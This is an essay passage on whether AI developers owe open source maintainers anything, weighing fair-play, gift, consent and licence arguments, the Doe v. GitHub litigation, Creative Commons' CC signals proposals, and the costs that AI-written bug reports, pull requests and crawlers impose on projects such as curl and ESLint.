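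AI developers can comply with a permissive licence without giving anything up. Copyleft is closer to a farmers' rota, in which each farmer does a share of the work and benefits from the others' shares. Everyone who distributes a changed version of Linux gives up the chance to keep the changes secret, and gains because others do the same. An AI developer that sold a changed version of Linux and hid the source code would be treating the other contributors unfairly as well as infringing copyright. But if it runs Linux only on its own servers, it complies without doing anything, and no open source licence could make it pay.

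An unwritten rule might be enough to create a fair-play duty to contribute. Buytaert openly blames Drupal's "Takers", though he welcomes people who only use the software. So some projects have a norm that some companies should contribute, but it is hard to find a general rule that users of open source must.

The contributors have not accepted such a rule either. The farmers' rota assigns each farmer nights to stand guard, but no rule obliges a maintainer to keep maintaining, and Lasse Collin could have stopped work on xz whenever he liked. Projects have many rules about how to contribute but hardly any that require people to contribute. Under Hart's principle, people who have submitted to a restriction have a right to similar submission from others, so it is odd to demand from users a submission that no contributor has made.

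Simmons doubts that rules matter this much. He points out that a group could divide its burdens fairly without setting any rules beforehand, and that a member could still fail to do their part. Housemates often do this, and one who never cleans the kitchen can't use the lack of a rota as an excuse. But housemates all understand that those who cook there will also clean, whereas users of open source software generally understand that they may take it and owe nothing.

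Tosi treats burdens as essential, because without them there is no debt of fairness. A programmer who writes a library for her own use and then publishes it loses nothing when a million people copy it. Maintaining it for them is a burden, because she has to read their reports and repair features she never uses. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for upkeep than for the original writing. This is another reason to think that fair play applies better to running software than to training on it, since a trained model no longer needs anyone to maintain the code it was trained on.

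### Goods that the author could have sold

Several defenders of fair play accept that a gang has no claim on the people it throws books at, but try to explain why other unrequested benefits are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a village that needs a fence to keep out tigers. The fence will protect everyone or no one, so the builders cannot offer it only to those who want to pay. A villager who refuses to help gather wood therefore seems unfair, whereas the gang could have asked whether anyone wanted a book. In a 1982 passage that Cullity quotes, Arneson required that the benefit be non-excludable, meaning that it is not practical to keep anyone from enjoying it. Arneson also required that the group could not have attracted enough help by offering private rewards.

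Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, sets three conditions for a duty to contribute to public goods that people cannot avoid receiving. The goods must be worth the effort, people must share the costs and benefits fairly, and the goods must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning we can assume everyone needs them for a satisfactory life. His main example is national defence.

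Software largely fails to meet these conditions. Someone who writes a library can sell it or keep it secret, as many companies do. Once it is open source, nobody can be kept from using it, but only because the author chose to publish it that way. Finley explains that, with ordinary goods, respect for people's liberty requires the two sides to agree on a price first, and that this is often impossible with something like national defence. Open source authors were able to set a price first and chose zero. Many can also earn money from support or hosting, as Acquia does with Drupal.

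Few open source libraries seem necessary for a satisfactory life. OpenSSL may come close, now that so much banking and shopping happens online. But everyone with a bank account benefits from it, so by Klosko's reasoning the whole public would share its cost, probably through taxes, and AI developers would have no special obligation.

None of this defeats the argument by itself, because the conditions protect people who never chose the benefit. A bus company can keep passengers off its buses, but dodging the fare is still unfair. Klosko reports general agreement that fair play covers benefits people can be excluded from when they take them. He gives the example of a potluck supper, where a guest who eats everyone else's food without bringing a dish acts wrongly. Arneson's more recent wording, which Finley quotes, covers goods that people can decline and exempts only those who decline them,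 and AI developers do not decline open source software.

But Klosko's guests all understand that each is expected to bring a dish. If the invitation had said that nobody need bring anything, a guest who came empty-handed every week might be ungracious, but it would be strange to call him unfair. An open source licence is much more like this second invitation.

A defender of the fair play argument can say that open source developers had no free choice, because charging would have ruined what they wanted to make. If SymPy had been a commercial product, fewer people would have worked on it, and it would probably not come with PyTorch. That may well be true, but it explains only why the developers let everyone use the software. A railway without ticket barriers also lets everyone in, because barriers are a nuisance, but it still charges a fare. Open source projects have neither barriers nor fares,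 and whether that makes the software a gift is a separate question about what licences mean.

### Unfairness without harm

The best case for a debt without a stated price starts from Cullity's account of why free riding is wrong. Someone who dodges a bus fare may harm nobody, since the bus would have run anyway. Cullity argues that she still acts unfairly because she gives herself "objectionably preferential treatment". She allows herself to ride for free, which is possible only because other passengers accept that they must pay and so keep the buses running.

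Cullity needs a way to stop this reasoning from supporting every uninvited bill. Suppose elves repair the shoes you left outside your door and then charge you. You may refuse to pay even if the work is worth the money, because practically everyone would be worse off if we let everyone send bills for services nobody asked for. But in a town where leaving shoes outside is the customary way to ask for repairs, a newcomer owes the money even if nobody told him about the custom. Under Cullity's full principle, it is unfair not to meet a scheme's requirements if the scheme leaves you better off even after you pay, treating all similar demands as binding would not make practically everyone worse off, and you are not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

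Even this version is about people who fail to do what a scheme requires of them. Local custom also counts for a lot in it, and open source custom lets users take the software for free.

It is also unclear what special privilege an AI developer is claiming. If the privilege is using the software for free, everyone has it, including the people who write it. If it is using the software while leaving the upkeep to others, the company depends on other people not doing the same. But nearly all users do this, and a library with a million users may need only a handful of maintainers. In an example from Simmons, a community bans watering lawns in the evening to protect the water pressure. A resident who waters anyway is being unfair, even though the pressure would hold up if half the residents watered. This doesn't carry over to open source, because the ban applied to everyone and no project has told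 all its users to help.

Koltonski's version avoids this difficulty because it asks only whether someone relies on a cooperative scheme in pursuing their own plans. Anyone who does must bear a proportional share of the members' sacrifices, even if those plans go badly. The head of the research firm must therefore pay for the concerts even if the music puts her candidates off, and an AI developer could not excuse itself by pointing to its losses. This is probably the form of the principle that best supports an obligation on companies that build their products on jointly maintained software.

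This argument may imply obligations that people don't have, though. Suppose that the residents of a street plant their front gardens together and a photographer makes a living from pictures of them. She relies on their scheme every working day, but she is not obviously unfair if she gives them nothing. Tosi accepts Ronald Dworkin's point that someone who stops to enjoy a street musician and then walks on without paying may be selfish but violates no obligation. People benefit from one another's efforts all the time, and most of those benefits create no obligation to give something back.

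Cullity's test about similar demands can narrow the duty. If everyone who installed a package owed its maintainers money, a student who installed PyTorch would also owe the maintainers of SymPy, mpmath and several other projects. Tracking these debts would cost more than they were worth, and practically everyone would be worse off. A duty on large companies that build products on a package might pass the test, since they can keep the records and other users would gain from better upkeep. But fairness would then require the same of a large bank or retailer that relied on the package as heavily as an AI developer does.

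### Four cases

No rule requires payment from an AI developer that runs Linux and contributes nothing, another that uses a small library maintained by a single volunteer, a student who uses the same library, or a firm that pays its staff to improve a project it uses.

| Case | Takes the software knowingly | Several parties share the upkeep | Bears part of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer that runs Linux | Yes | Yes | No |
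| AI developer that uses a volunteer's library | Yes, or could easily find out | No | No |
| Student who uses the same library | Yes, or could easily find out | No | No |
| Firm that pays staff to improve a project | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument is most convincing for Linux, where many companies and individuals share the work and each can rely on the others to keep going. If the other large users also expect one another to help, the AI developer is rather like the farmer who stays in bed. By Tosi's standard it still owes nothing beyond what the licence requires, while by Koltonski's it owes a proportional share. But any debt is to those who share the work, many of which are large companies.

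Whether a firm that uses the volunteer's library without paying violates fair play depends on whether the other users pay. Take again the ten firms to which a library was worth $30,000 a year each. If nine of them paid $10,000 each and the tenth paid nothing, the nine could fairly complain. But if none of them paid, none would be free riding on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that when nobody pays for a public good, it is hard to see how any one non-contributor treats the rest unfairly. Only the maintainer could then complain, and he offered the library without asking for anything back. The fair play argument is therefore weakest for the volunteer maintainer, the person most people have in mind when they say that AI companies should pay, though he may still have a claim based on gratitude or harm.

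The student runs the same installation command as the company and knows as much about the library, so whatever debt a company incurs just by downloading it, she incurs too. Simmons suggests that people should share the burden in proportion to their benefits. If a firm that gains $30,000 a year from the library owes $10,000, a student who gains $30 owes $10. She would owe nothing if the library and the bill together left her worse off than having neither, since Cullity thinks refusing is fair in that case. Otherwise, excusing her completely requires either the point about the cost of keeping track or a separate principle that those who can afford more should pay more.

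A firm that pays its staff to improve the project is doing its part even if it acts out of self-interest, just as the farmers who stand guard are also protecting their own houses. It may still not be doing enough if it runs the software on 100,000 machines and pays for one engineer. If it adds features that volunteers then have to maintain, it may even increase the burden on everyone else. Its work also counts only towards the projects it helps, so having a large team on JAX does not count as contributing to mpmath.

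At its strongest, the argument shows that an AI developer acts unfairly if it knowingly builds on a project that several parties maintain on the understanding that those who gain most will help, and contributes nothing. This holds even if its use leaves the others no worse off. The understanding has to exist, and the company has to be able to find out about it. Projects could create one without changing their licences by publicly stating what they expect of large companies. A company that ignored such a statement would be closer to the passenger who walks past the ticket machine, although paying would still not be a condition of using the software. Even then, showing that someone is behaving unreasonably does not yet justify forcing them to pay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about the tiger fence.

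## Whether an open source licence already settles what is owed

One objection to the fair play argument is that open source authors chose to charge nothing. Some people think this settles the matter, because the authors set the terms and offered their work to everyone, including companies. On this view, a company that keeps to those terms has done all that the authors asked of it.

Suppose that in 2012 a programmer published a small library that converts dates from many formats into one, and released it under the MIT licence, which is permissive. Today an AI developer runs the library on its servers, trains its models on the code, and sells an agent that installs the library for customers. It has never paid her. Now suppose instead that she had chosen the GNU General Public License, which is copyleft, and everything else had happened the same way.

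### An offer to everyone

The MIT licence lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", which includes selling copies. A programmer who chose this licence could instead have sold her library or kept businesses from using it. Billing an AI company on her behalf would treat her as if she hadn't meant her offer.

In *Open Source Is Free Like A Flower* (2006), the programmer Phil Haack compares open source to flowers in a shared courtyard. One or two volunteers look after them, and all the neighbours enjoy them without any moral duty to help. If the volunteers stop, nobody has a right to complain to them, but everybody loses the flowers. Haack therefore thinks that users who can help should do so out of self-interest. A company that relies on a date library, for example, would have to find and learn a replacement if the author gave up.

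Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, is blunter. In *The Mendicant Maintainerati*, he tells maintainers that, licence conditions aside, nobody owes anything for using open source. "Gifts are gifts in part because they don't create debts," he writes. The date library's author presumably built on other people's free code herself, and on this view she owes them nothing either.

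Mitchell wrote this partly to protect maintainers, who often feel that publishing code has committed them to supporting it. McQuaid's *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing* draws on his years of maintaining Homebrew, a program that installs other software, and argues that the licences prove maintainers have no obligations to their users. Brett Cannon, who helps develop Python, agrees in *The social contract of open source* on snarky.ca.

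It doesn't follow that users owe maintainers nothing. Someone who cooks dinner for friends has no duty to cook again next week, but the friends may still owe thanks. One of Cannon's readers, in a post also called *The social contract of open source*, repeats his description of each code change as a gift left on the maintainer's front yard and concludes that companies that benefit so much should give something back.

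Mitchell's own rule also limits the argument. He says that existing code is free, but that when users ask for new code, documentation or help, maintainers should start by expecting to be paid. The 2012 release was a gift, but the fix that the AI developer will need next month doesn't exist yet, and the author never promised it.

The objection largely succeeds for running the software. Both licences allow a company to run the library for any purpose, so the company does not owe the author payment for her code. Whether it owes her anything else depends on what someone who accepts a gift can owe the giver, and on whether she gave everything the company took.

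### What a gift can ask for

A licence permits copying that could otherwise infringe the author's copyright, but it was never meant to list everything that decent behaviour requires. A guest told to "stay as long as you like" has permission to stay for a year, but is still behaving badly if they never wash up. Nate Graham (2026), in *Legal obligations vs social contracts*, makes a similar distinction about people who package open source software for others. They must obey the licence, but licences don't settle who should handle bug reports about old versions. Graham traces a heated argument over that question to the gap between legal duties and the social contract.

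If the code was a gift, the obvious response is gratitude. Gratitude is a real obligation, and someone who accepts a neighbour's help for years and then refuses to lend a ladder does something wrong. But nobody can collect gratitude like a debt. A lender can name the sum, demand it when it falls due, and go to court. A giver who demands payment shows that it wasn't a gift, so the recipient decides how and when to show thanks.

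How much gratitude is due also depends on the giver's motive. *Unavoidable Ethical Questions About Open Source*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, calling the sharing of useful knowledge "a fundamental act of friendship". If the date library's author published it in that spirit, the company has good reason to thank her. It has less reason to thank a rival that released a training framework to recruit engineers or to make its own tools the standard.

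A company could show gratitude to a library's author by crediting her, taking care not to waste her time, or giving her money if she can no longer afford to keep the library going. Gratitude doesn't fix the amount of any of these, and neither does the library's value to the company. A $5,000 grant could be a perfectly good thank-you for software that saves the company millions. Gratitude therefore gives AI developers a reason to support maintainers, but it can't justify a formula for how much they owe, and it would be odd for a government to enforce gratitude.

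### Exploitation

A person can agree to a deal, gain from it and still be exploited. In the usual example, a passing captain offers to rescue a sailor adrift at sea in return for everything the sailor owns. The sailor accepts and is better off than if the captain had sailed on, but the captain has taken advantage of his desperation. So companies do not necessarily treat the author fairly just because she published voluntarily.

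Rickard wrote *Is Open Source Free Riding Bad?* soon after the Log4j fault became public. He points out that nobody forces open source developers to do the work, that they gain job offers, consulting and the pleasure of seeing others use their software, and that a thousand users burden them no more than one. He also suspects that free competitors would have replaced Log4j if it had charged companies. But he admits the exchange looks uneven.

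An uneven exchange is not necessarily exploitative. The captain does wrong because he uses the sailor's lack of any alternative to get more out of him. The author of the date library was not desperate in 2012, and a company that downloads her code without contacting her puts no pressure on her.

The comparison with the captain fits upkeep better. A maintainer may know that thousands of businesses will have trouble if she stops, and may find it hard to walk away. Mitchell describes users who plead in public bug reports that they will lose a client or a job unless someone helps at once, and he has seen people do this as a deliberate tactic. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that sends an unpaid maintainer an urgent request and counts on her conscience comes close to exploiting her. It can easily avoid this by paying for the work or writing the fix itself.

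McQuaid would answer that the maintainer can always say no, and that maintainers burn out because they don't realise this. That is good advice for her, but it doesn't excuse the company if it knows she won't refuse and relies on that.

### Consent from before large-scale training

In 2012 an open source author could expect companies to run her library and sell products that contained it, but not to train models on it. So the claim that she agreed to every use is weaker for training than for running the library.

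Defenders of the licence reply that permission for any use includes uses that nobody thought of. Rick Anderson, a university librarian, argues along these lines in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026). He is writing about academic articles, many of which carry licences from Creative Commons, a non-profit whose licences do for writing and images roughly what open source licences do for code. Authors exercised control over their work when they granted an irrevocable licence, so he asks on what basis they expect to control it now. He adds that supporters of open access were already asking for automated analysis of the literature in 2006.

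But people give broad permissions with certain uses in mind, and a new use can be so different that the permission no longer reflects what they wanted. In 2019 it emerged that IBM had built a dataset for training facial recognition largely from photographs shared on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. Writing for Creative Commons, Anna Tumadóttir (2026) treats the case in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* as a clash between the licences as legal tools and the intentions of the people who shared. Creative Commons said at the time that copyright was the wrong tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. The photographers had still given permission to copy, but it would be hard to say that they had agreed to facial recognition.

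Programmers also based their choice of licence on assumptions. A programmer with almost 30 years in open source writes on jmmv.dev that he came to prefer permissive licences because he thought they would bring his code to more people. He accepted the risk that somebody would use it selfishly, because turning another person's project into a rival product took real effort. Coding agents have removed most of that effort, and he is now considering the strict Affero licence for future work. He is worried about copied projects rather than training, but his change of mind shows that an author can want different terms once the technology changes.

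A reasonable test is whether the author would have chosen the same licence had she known that AI models would be trained on her code. Many authors would have, since they wanted their code used as widely as possible, and some are pleased that models learned from it. Others would have refused. A company can't know an author's answer without asking her, though her later behaviour is some evidence. If she published a new version in 2026 under the same licence, knowing what AI developers do with public code, her consent covers that version much better than the 2012 one. This evidence is imperfect, because no open source licence would have let her exclude AI developers.

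The copyleft author has a better complaint, because she offered her code on the condition that people who built on it and passed it on would share their versions too. Mitchell's *This Mess We're In* quotes Stallman's reasoning that since companies use copyright to stop people from sharing, programmers who cooperate can use it to give one another an advantage. An AI developer that trains a closed commercial model on her code takes an advantage she meant for programmers who cooperate. It may not have breached the licence, but it can't claim that she offered the code to everyone and expected nothing in return.

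Human programmers have always been free to read copyleft code, learn from it and write closed software. If training a model is like reading, copyleft doesn't restrict training either. The comparison is much weaker when a model reproduces fifty lines of a particular library than when it applies general habits learned from millions of files.

Even an author whose consent did not cover training has no clear claim to money. She might reasonably ask the company to leave her code out of its next model, or to credit her, but a claim to payment would need a further reason, such as a loss that the training caused her.

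### What the clauses require

Nearly everyone who defends the gift view agrees that users must meet the licence's conditions, so it matters whether AI developers do. Most open source licences have an attribution clause. The one in the MIT licence requires the copyright notice and the permission text to appear "in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The General Public License also requires a notice, in addition to its rule about sharing changed versions.

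Both conditions depend on copyright, so they apply only when somebody does something that would otherwise need the author's permission, such as distributing a copy. Copyright covers the text of the date library but not the method it uses, so a programmer who studies the library and writes a different one needs no licence. A company that trains a model on the library copies its text into a dataset, but if the law allows that copying without permission, the company needs no licence and can ignore the conditions.

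| What the company or its model does | Permissive library | Copyleft library |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it on its own servers | Nothing further required | Nothing further required |
| Trains a model on it | Depends on whether the law requires permission | The same, with a dispute over whether the model must be shared |
| Writes out a long passage of it for a customer | The notice should come with the passage | The notice, and the same terms for a distributed program that contains the passage |
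| Installs it in a product that a customer distributes | The customer must keep the notice | The customer may have to publish the product's source code |

Most companies can easily meet the requirements for installing packages, because a package normally comes with its licence file. But if a dentist's booking page became a product for other dentists, a copyleft package in it could create a duty that nobody had mentioned to her.

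Creative Commons has faced the same difficulty with its own licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts that in many cases their conditions do not apply to AI training, and that some countries allow training whatever the licence. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, Creative Commons advises that a model trained on material under ShareAlike, its version of copyleft, should carry the same licence if the company shares the model publicly, and so should any output it shares publicly. Anderson asks how anyone could license output that, in the United States, has no copyright owner. The advice also leaves the same gap as copyleft, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't share it publicly.

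If training needs no permission, authors gain little from switching to stricter terms. Shanna Hollich (2026) warns in *Keeping the Internet Human* that restrictive Creative Commons licences hinder people who want to reuse a work and do little to prevent AI use. Much the same applies to software licences. Moving the date library from MIT to copyleft would affect a small firm that wants to include it in a closed product, but might make no difference to a company that trains on it.

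The company's defence that it kept the licence's terms looks weakest for the model's output. A model that writes out fifty lines of the date library without the notice appears to omit the one thing the permissive licence required. The library's author can then claim the notice or an end to the copying, but the clause provides for no fee.

### Doe v. GitHub and the other rulings

In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers who had published code on GitHub sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in California over Copilot and Codex, two tools that write code. The tools' models had been trained on billions of lines of public code. The programmers said that Copilot could reproduce their work almost word for word while leaving out their names, copyright notices and licence terms.

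The plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Github* made their main claim under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that forbids removing copyright information from a work, rather than relying on an ordinary claim of copyright infringement. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim in June 2024. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, the question on appeal was whether the law covers only identical copies.

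The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026 in an opinion by Judge Eric Miller (*Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, 2026). The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore sue. But it held that Copilot does not "remove or alter" copyright information, because it creates new works that never contained it. On this reasoning, someone who retypes the date library without the author's name may have infringed her copyright, but has not removed her name from a copy.

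The programmers also argued that the companies removed copyright information when they prepared the training data. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, quotes the court as saying the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open source projects, told him that people could easily read too much into the decision.

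The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract before the district court, one against all the defendants for breaking open source licences and one against GitHub alone for selling licensed code. These may matter more than the claim that failed. A company can defend itself against an infringement claim by showing that it didn't need permission to copy, but that doesn't automatically excuse it from a promise. The programmers would still have to show that the licences are contracts covering what Copilot does, and that copyright law doesn't override these claims.

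Supporters of open source disagree about the ruling. Duane O'Brien of the Open Source Initiative told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had not decided whether the companies honoured the licences, and that anyone who builds on the code should keep the notices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had filed a brief on the other side. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the ruling a win for programmers, because the lawsuit would have expanded a narrow rule into a broad new source of liability. A broad rule about missing notices could also make programmers who reuse code liable.

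Courts have said more about training on books, news, images and song lyrics, and they disagree. Hollich lists several decisions. One US court found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and another found in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* that it was not. A German court ruled against OpenAI for storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them. A British court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store the works. In *Like Company v. Google*, a European case, training was lawful under an exception for text and data mining, but output might still infringe.

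None of those cases concerned software, so they give the author of the date library only a rough guide. Her legal position is probably weakest on training and better on long copied passages. It also varies by country, which is awkward for a moral argument that rests on the licence. If a company owed her only compliance with the licence terms, its obligations for the same use would differ between countries.

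### Creative Commons' call for reciprocity

One idea that could fill this gap is reciprocity, which Creative Commons called for in April 2025. Reciprocity means that benefits received call for a fitting return. Creative Commons argued that its licences had always had a social side as well as a legal one. On this view, someone who marks a photograph with its symbol joins an agreement to share "for all of us", and companies that take on a huge scale without giving credit or help have broken that agreement. It held that those who benefit from the commons and can give back should do so.

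This requires less than a debt would. Creative Commons rejected any compulsory one-for-one exchange, and its examples of a fitting return include credit, support for infrastructure, and the release of model weights. Nothing is required of a student who can't afford to give. Unlike fair play, this does not need a cooperative scheme with rules. The difficulty is showing that people agreed to it. Creative Commons says that people share openly while expecting something back, but Mitchell and Haack published work without expecting anything, and there is no reason to think that the date library's author accepted either view when she chose a licence.

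In June 2025, Creative Commons made a practical proposal called CC signals, which would let the holder of a collection attach a machine-readable request about its use in AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a holder could ask for credit, for money or in-kind support, for a contribution to the wider "ecosystem", or for use only in open source models. Creative Commons planned a first test version for November 2025.

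Many people disliked the CC Signals proposal. The technologist Doug Belshaw, in *Is CC Signals the new robots.txt?*, called the signals little more than a polite request, which the companies with most to gain would ignore. He also thought they made sharing transactional. Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* summarised the views of hundreds of people. Some said the proposal made AI training look legitimate without protecting creators, and others wanted a way to refuse altogether. Creative Commons conceded that the design suited holders of large datasets and did not meet individual creators' needs.

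By December 2025 Creative Commons had pilots instead of a test version. One, with Mozilla on a platform for sharing datasets, was meant to try out some legal enforcement. In April 2026 Creative Commons accepted that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It had considered adding AI conditions to its licences, but those licences deliberately avoid restricting anything that copyright allows. Its community was also split between people who would see the change as a betrayal and people who thought it essential.

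Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) set out a new plan the following month. It would require attribution and let holders of collections set enforceable conditions on access, with exemptions for public-interest uses. Anderson asked who would decide what counts as the public interest, and pointed out that conditions can't reach works already under irrevocable licences. Attribution is also limited because, as Harris (2026) concedes in *Advancing CC Signals*, a model's answer generally can't be traced to a particular training source. Creative Commons wants credit at least where a system looks up identifiable sources while it answers. For code, a tool could also compare its output with public projects and attach the notice when a long passage matches.

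By November 2026 CC signals had become a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, for example through a dataset download. Harris reports that a test version should appear in early 2027. The Wikimedia Foundation and several publishers and educational bodies were among those that helped plan it at a meeting in Chicago, but software projects have not been the focus.

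The contract would do little for the date library's author. Her licence lets anyone with a copy pass it on, so an AI developer could get the code elsewhere without agreeing to the contract. But the contract might suit a package registry, which could keep ordinary downloads free and put terms on bulk access. Belshaw's objection to making sharing transactional is weaker in that case, because the company would be paying for servers and staff while the code stayed free.

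## Costs that AI tools and crawlers impose on maintainers

Compensation means making up for a loss one has caused, so it is a separate ground for obligation from fair play and gratitude, which both depend on having received a benefit. An AI developer could owe maintainers compensation even if it used no open source software, and might owe none even if it ran Linux on a million machines. An open source licence settles little here, since the date library's author allowed everyone to copy and run her code but never agreed to read made-up bug reports about it.

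A claim to compensation requires a real loss, such as money or working hours, and somebody's conduct must have left the maintainer worse off than they would otherwise have been. The company must also be responsible, which is harder to show when a customer was operating its tool. Similarly, a hammer's manufacturer may have to pay if the head flies off in normal use, but not if someone hits a neighbour with it.

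Someone can be responsible for harm without having done anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship's crew kept the vessel tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

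### Invented faults

curl is a program and library that moves data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and the project puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full time since 2019. That year the project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report security faults. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, a post on Stenberg's blog, it paid out over $100,000 and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

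The bounty also gave people a reason to ask a chatbot for a fault and send in whatever it wrote. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyze one such report. The function it described as faulty did not exist, the crash never happened, and the model had made up the test output, but someone still had to investigate to find that out. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a security team of seven that was getting three or four reports a week. Several members usually worked on each report, which took them from hours to several days.

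InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* reports that by 2025 AI had written 20% of the submissions to curl's bug bounty and that only 5% of all submissions were valid, down from roughly 15% in 2024. The AI share is too small to explain the whole fall, because even if every AI-written report was invalid, only about 6% of the others were valid. Either many AI-written reports went unrecognised, or people were also writing worse reports themselves, perhaps for the money. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

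In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports of invented faults had practically stopped since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Models improved and curl stopped paying for reports within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Any claim curl has over invented faults therefore mainly covers 2025 and the first weeks of 2026.

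### Unwanted changes

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer has to review before it goes in. The best evidence on how AI has affected pull requests comes from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1.2 million pull requests made to 294 popular GitHub projects from 2023 to 2025, excluding those from accounts whose names marked them as bots. They then fitted a statistical model to the 2023 and 2024 data and used it to forecast 2025 as if the earlier pattern had continued.

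The projects together received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than forecast, or about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers accepted fell by only about 1% overall, but by 18% among people who sent a project a single pull request, from about half to about two in five.

That is a real change, but hardly the flood in the title. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors sent nearly all the rest. At a single project, Kibana, the weekly number rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to a third of the excess. The company Elastic develops Kibana, a tool for charting data, so paid staff probably did much of that extra reviewing.

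The researchers also could not see who had used AI, and they acknowledge that something else may have changed in 2025. To check their method, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come a year earlier. This produced a false effect for issues (reports and requests that users post) but not for pull requests, so their results on issues are weak. Their data end before the agents of 2026 and include no small projects.

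Maintainers' reactions may do more lasting damage than the extra reviewing. Of the 229 practitioners surveyed, 71% said they were likely to start closing suspicious submissions without review. Beginners' first attempts often look suspicious, and projects find their future maintainers among beginners. If a project runs out of maintainers years from now for this reason, nobody will be able to tell which company's tool was responsible.

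ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, has ended a scheme that paid outsiders for useful contributions. The scheme began in 2022 and had paid out $51,180 by the end of 2025, almost half of it in 2025, according to *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026). Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint, announced the end of the scheme on 13 November 2026 and said that the expense was not the reason. The project had decided not to pay for AI-written work and had asked contributors to say when they used AI, but some didn't. Strangers then began to accuse contributors in public and to send Zakas private warnings about them, while better models made the accusations harder to check.

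The people who lost most are human contributors who would have earned money from the scheme. Their claim against AI developers is weak, because ESLint welcomes AI-written changes and the trouble came from contributors who hid that they had used AI. Still, an AI developer can easily make its agents state in each pull request that they wrote it. A company that makes this disclosure easy to switch off bears a little of the blame.

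### Crawlers and downloads

The clearest case for compensation comes from Read the Docs, a service that hosts the manuals of many open source projects. It reported in 2024 that one AI crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of its files in a single month because a bug made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. The bandwidth cost Read the Docs more than $5,000, and it asked the crawler's owner to reimburse it. The loss can be measured in dollars, and the company that caused it could have prevented it. The claim doesn't depend on whether the company trained a model on the files.

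Crawling is especially expensive for sites that host code, because every old version of every file can have its own page. Blocking works only on crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler disguised as thousands of ordinary visitors costs the site's owner just as much, but the owner does not know whom to bill.

Package registries carry a much larger load, and AI's part in it is much less clear. Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central, reported in *Maven Central and the tragedy of the commons* that the registry had more than a trillion downloads in a year and that 1% of internet addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. Many of those addresses belonged to some of the world's largest companies. According to a later InfoQ interview with Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, 80% of the traffic comes from customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

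None of these figures isolates AI's share. A thousand machines can share one internet address, and downloads by Google's customers are not Google's own use. Sonatype's first figures also date from 2024, before coding agents were common, when the main cause of heavy downloading was automated rebuilds that fetch the same packages each time. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026), a blog post that relays a press report, reports that Fox listed AI code generation as one cause, alongside those rebuilds and security scanners.

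A registry has a fair complaint against any company that downloads wastefully, whatever its business, and most of these companies could fix the problem by keeping a local copy. Fox told the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that Maven Central had begun to limit its heaviest users. A company that evaded such a limit would clearly owe the registry the cost of its downloads. A registry that sets no limit has chosen to serve everyone, so it is harder to say that a particular user wronged it by adding to its costs.

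### Accurate reports

Since March 2026, curl's problem has been too many good security reports rather than invented faults. In May, Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that more than one report a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that most were detailed and good. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In an informal poll he ran, people from the Linux kernel, Python, Firefox and many other projects said they saw the same trend. In October, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded. curl now asks people to post less serious reports in public so that outsiders can help with them.

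An accurate report does maintainers no wrong, because the fault was already there, and reporting it doesn't oblige the reporter to fix it. But AI developers also sell tools that let anyone, including criminals, find faults. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes a fix, people run AI models over it to look for similar mistakes nearby. A fault that might have gone unnoticed for ten years can now become dangerous within weeks, so leaving it unfixed is riskier than it was, even for projects that have never received an AI-written report.

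Anthropic acted on something like this reasoning in April 2026, when it held back a model called Mythos and gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software first. Stenberg thought the alarm was mostly marketing. A Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but his team agreed that only one was a vulnerability.

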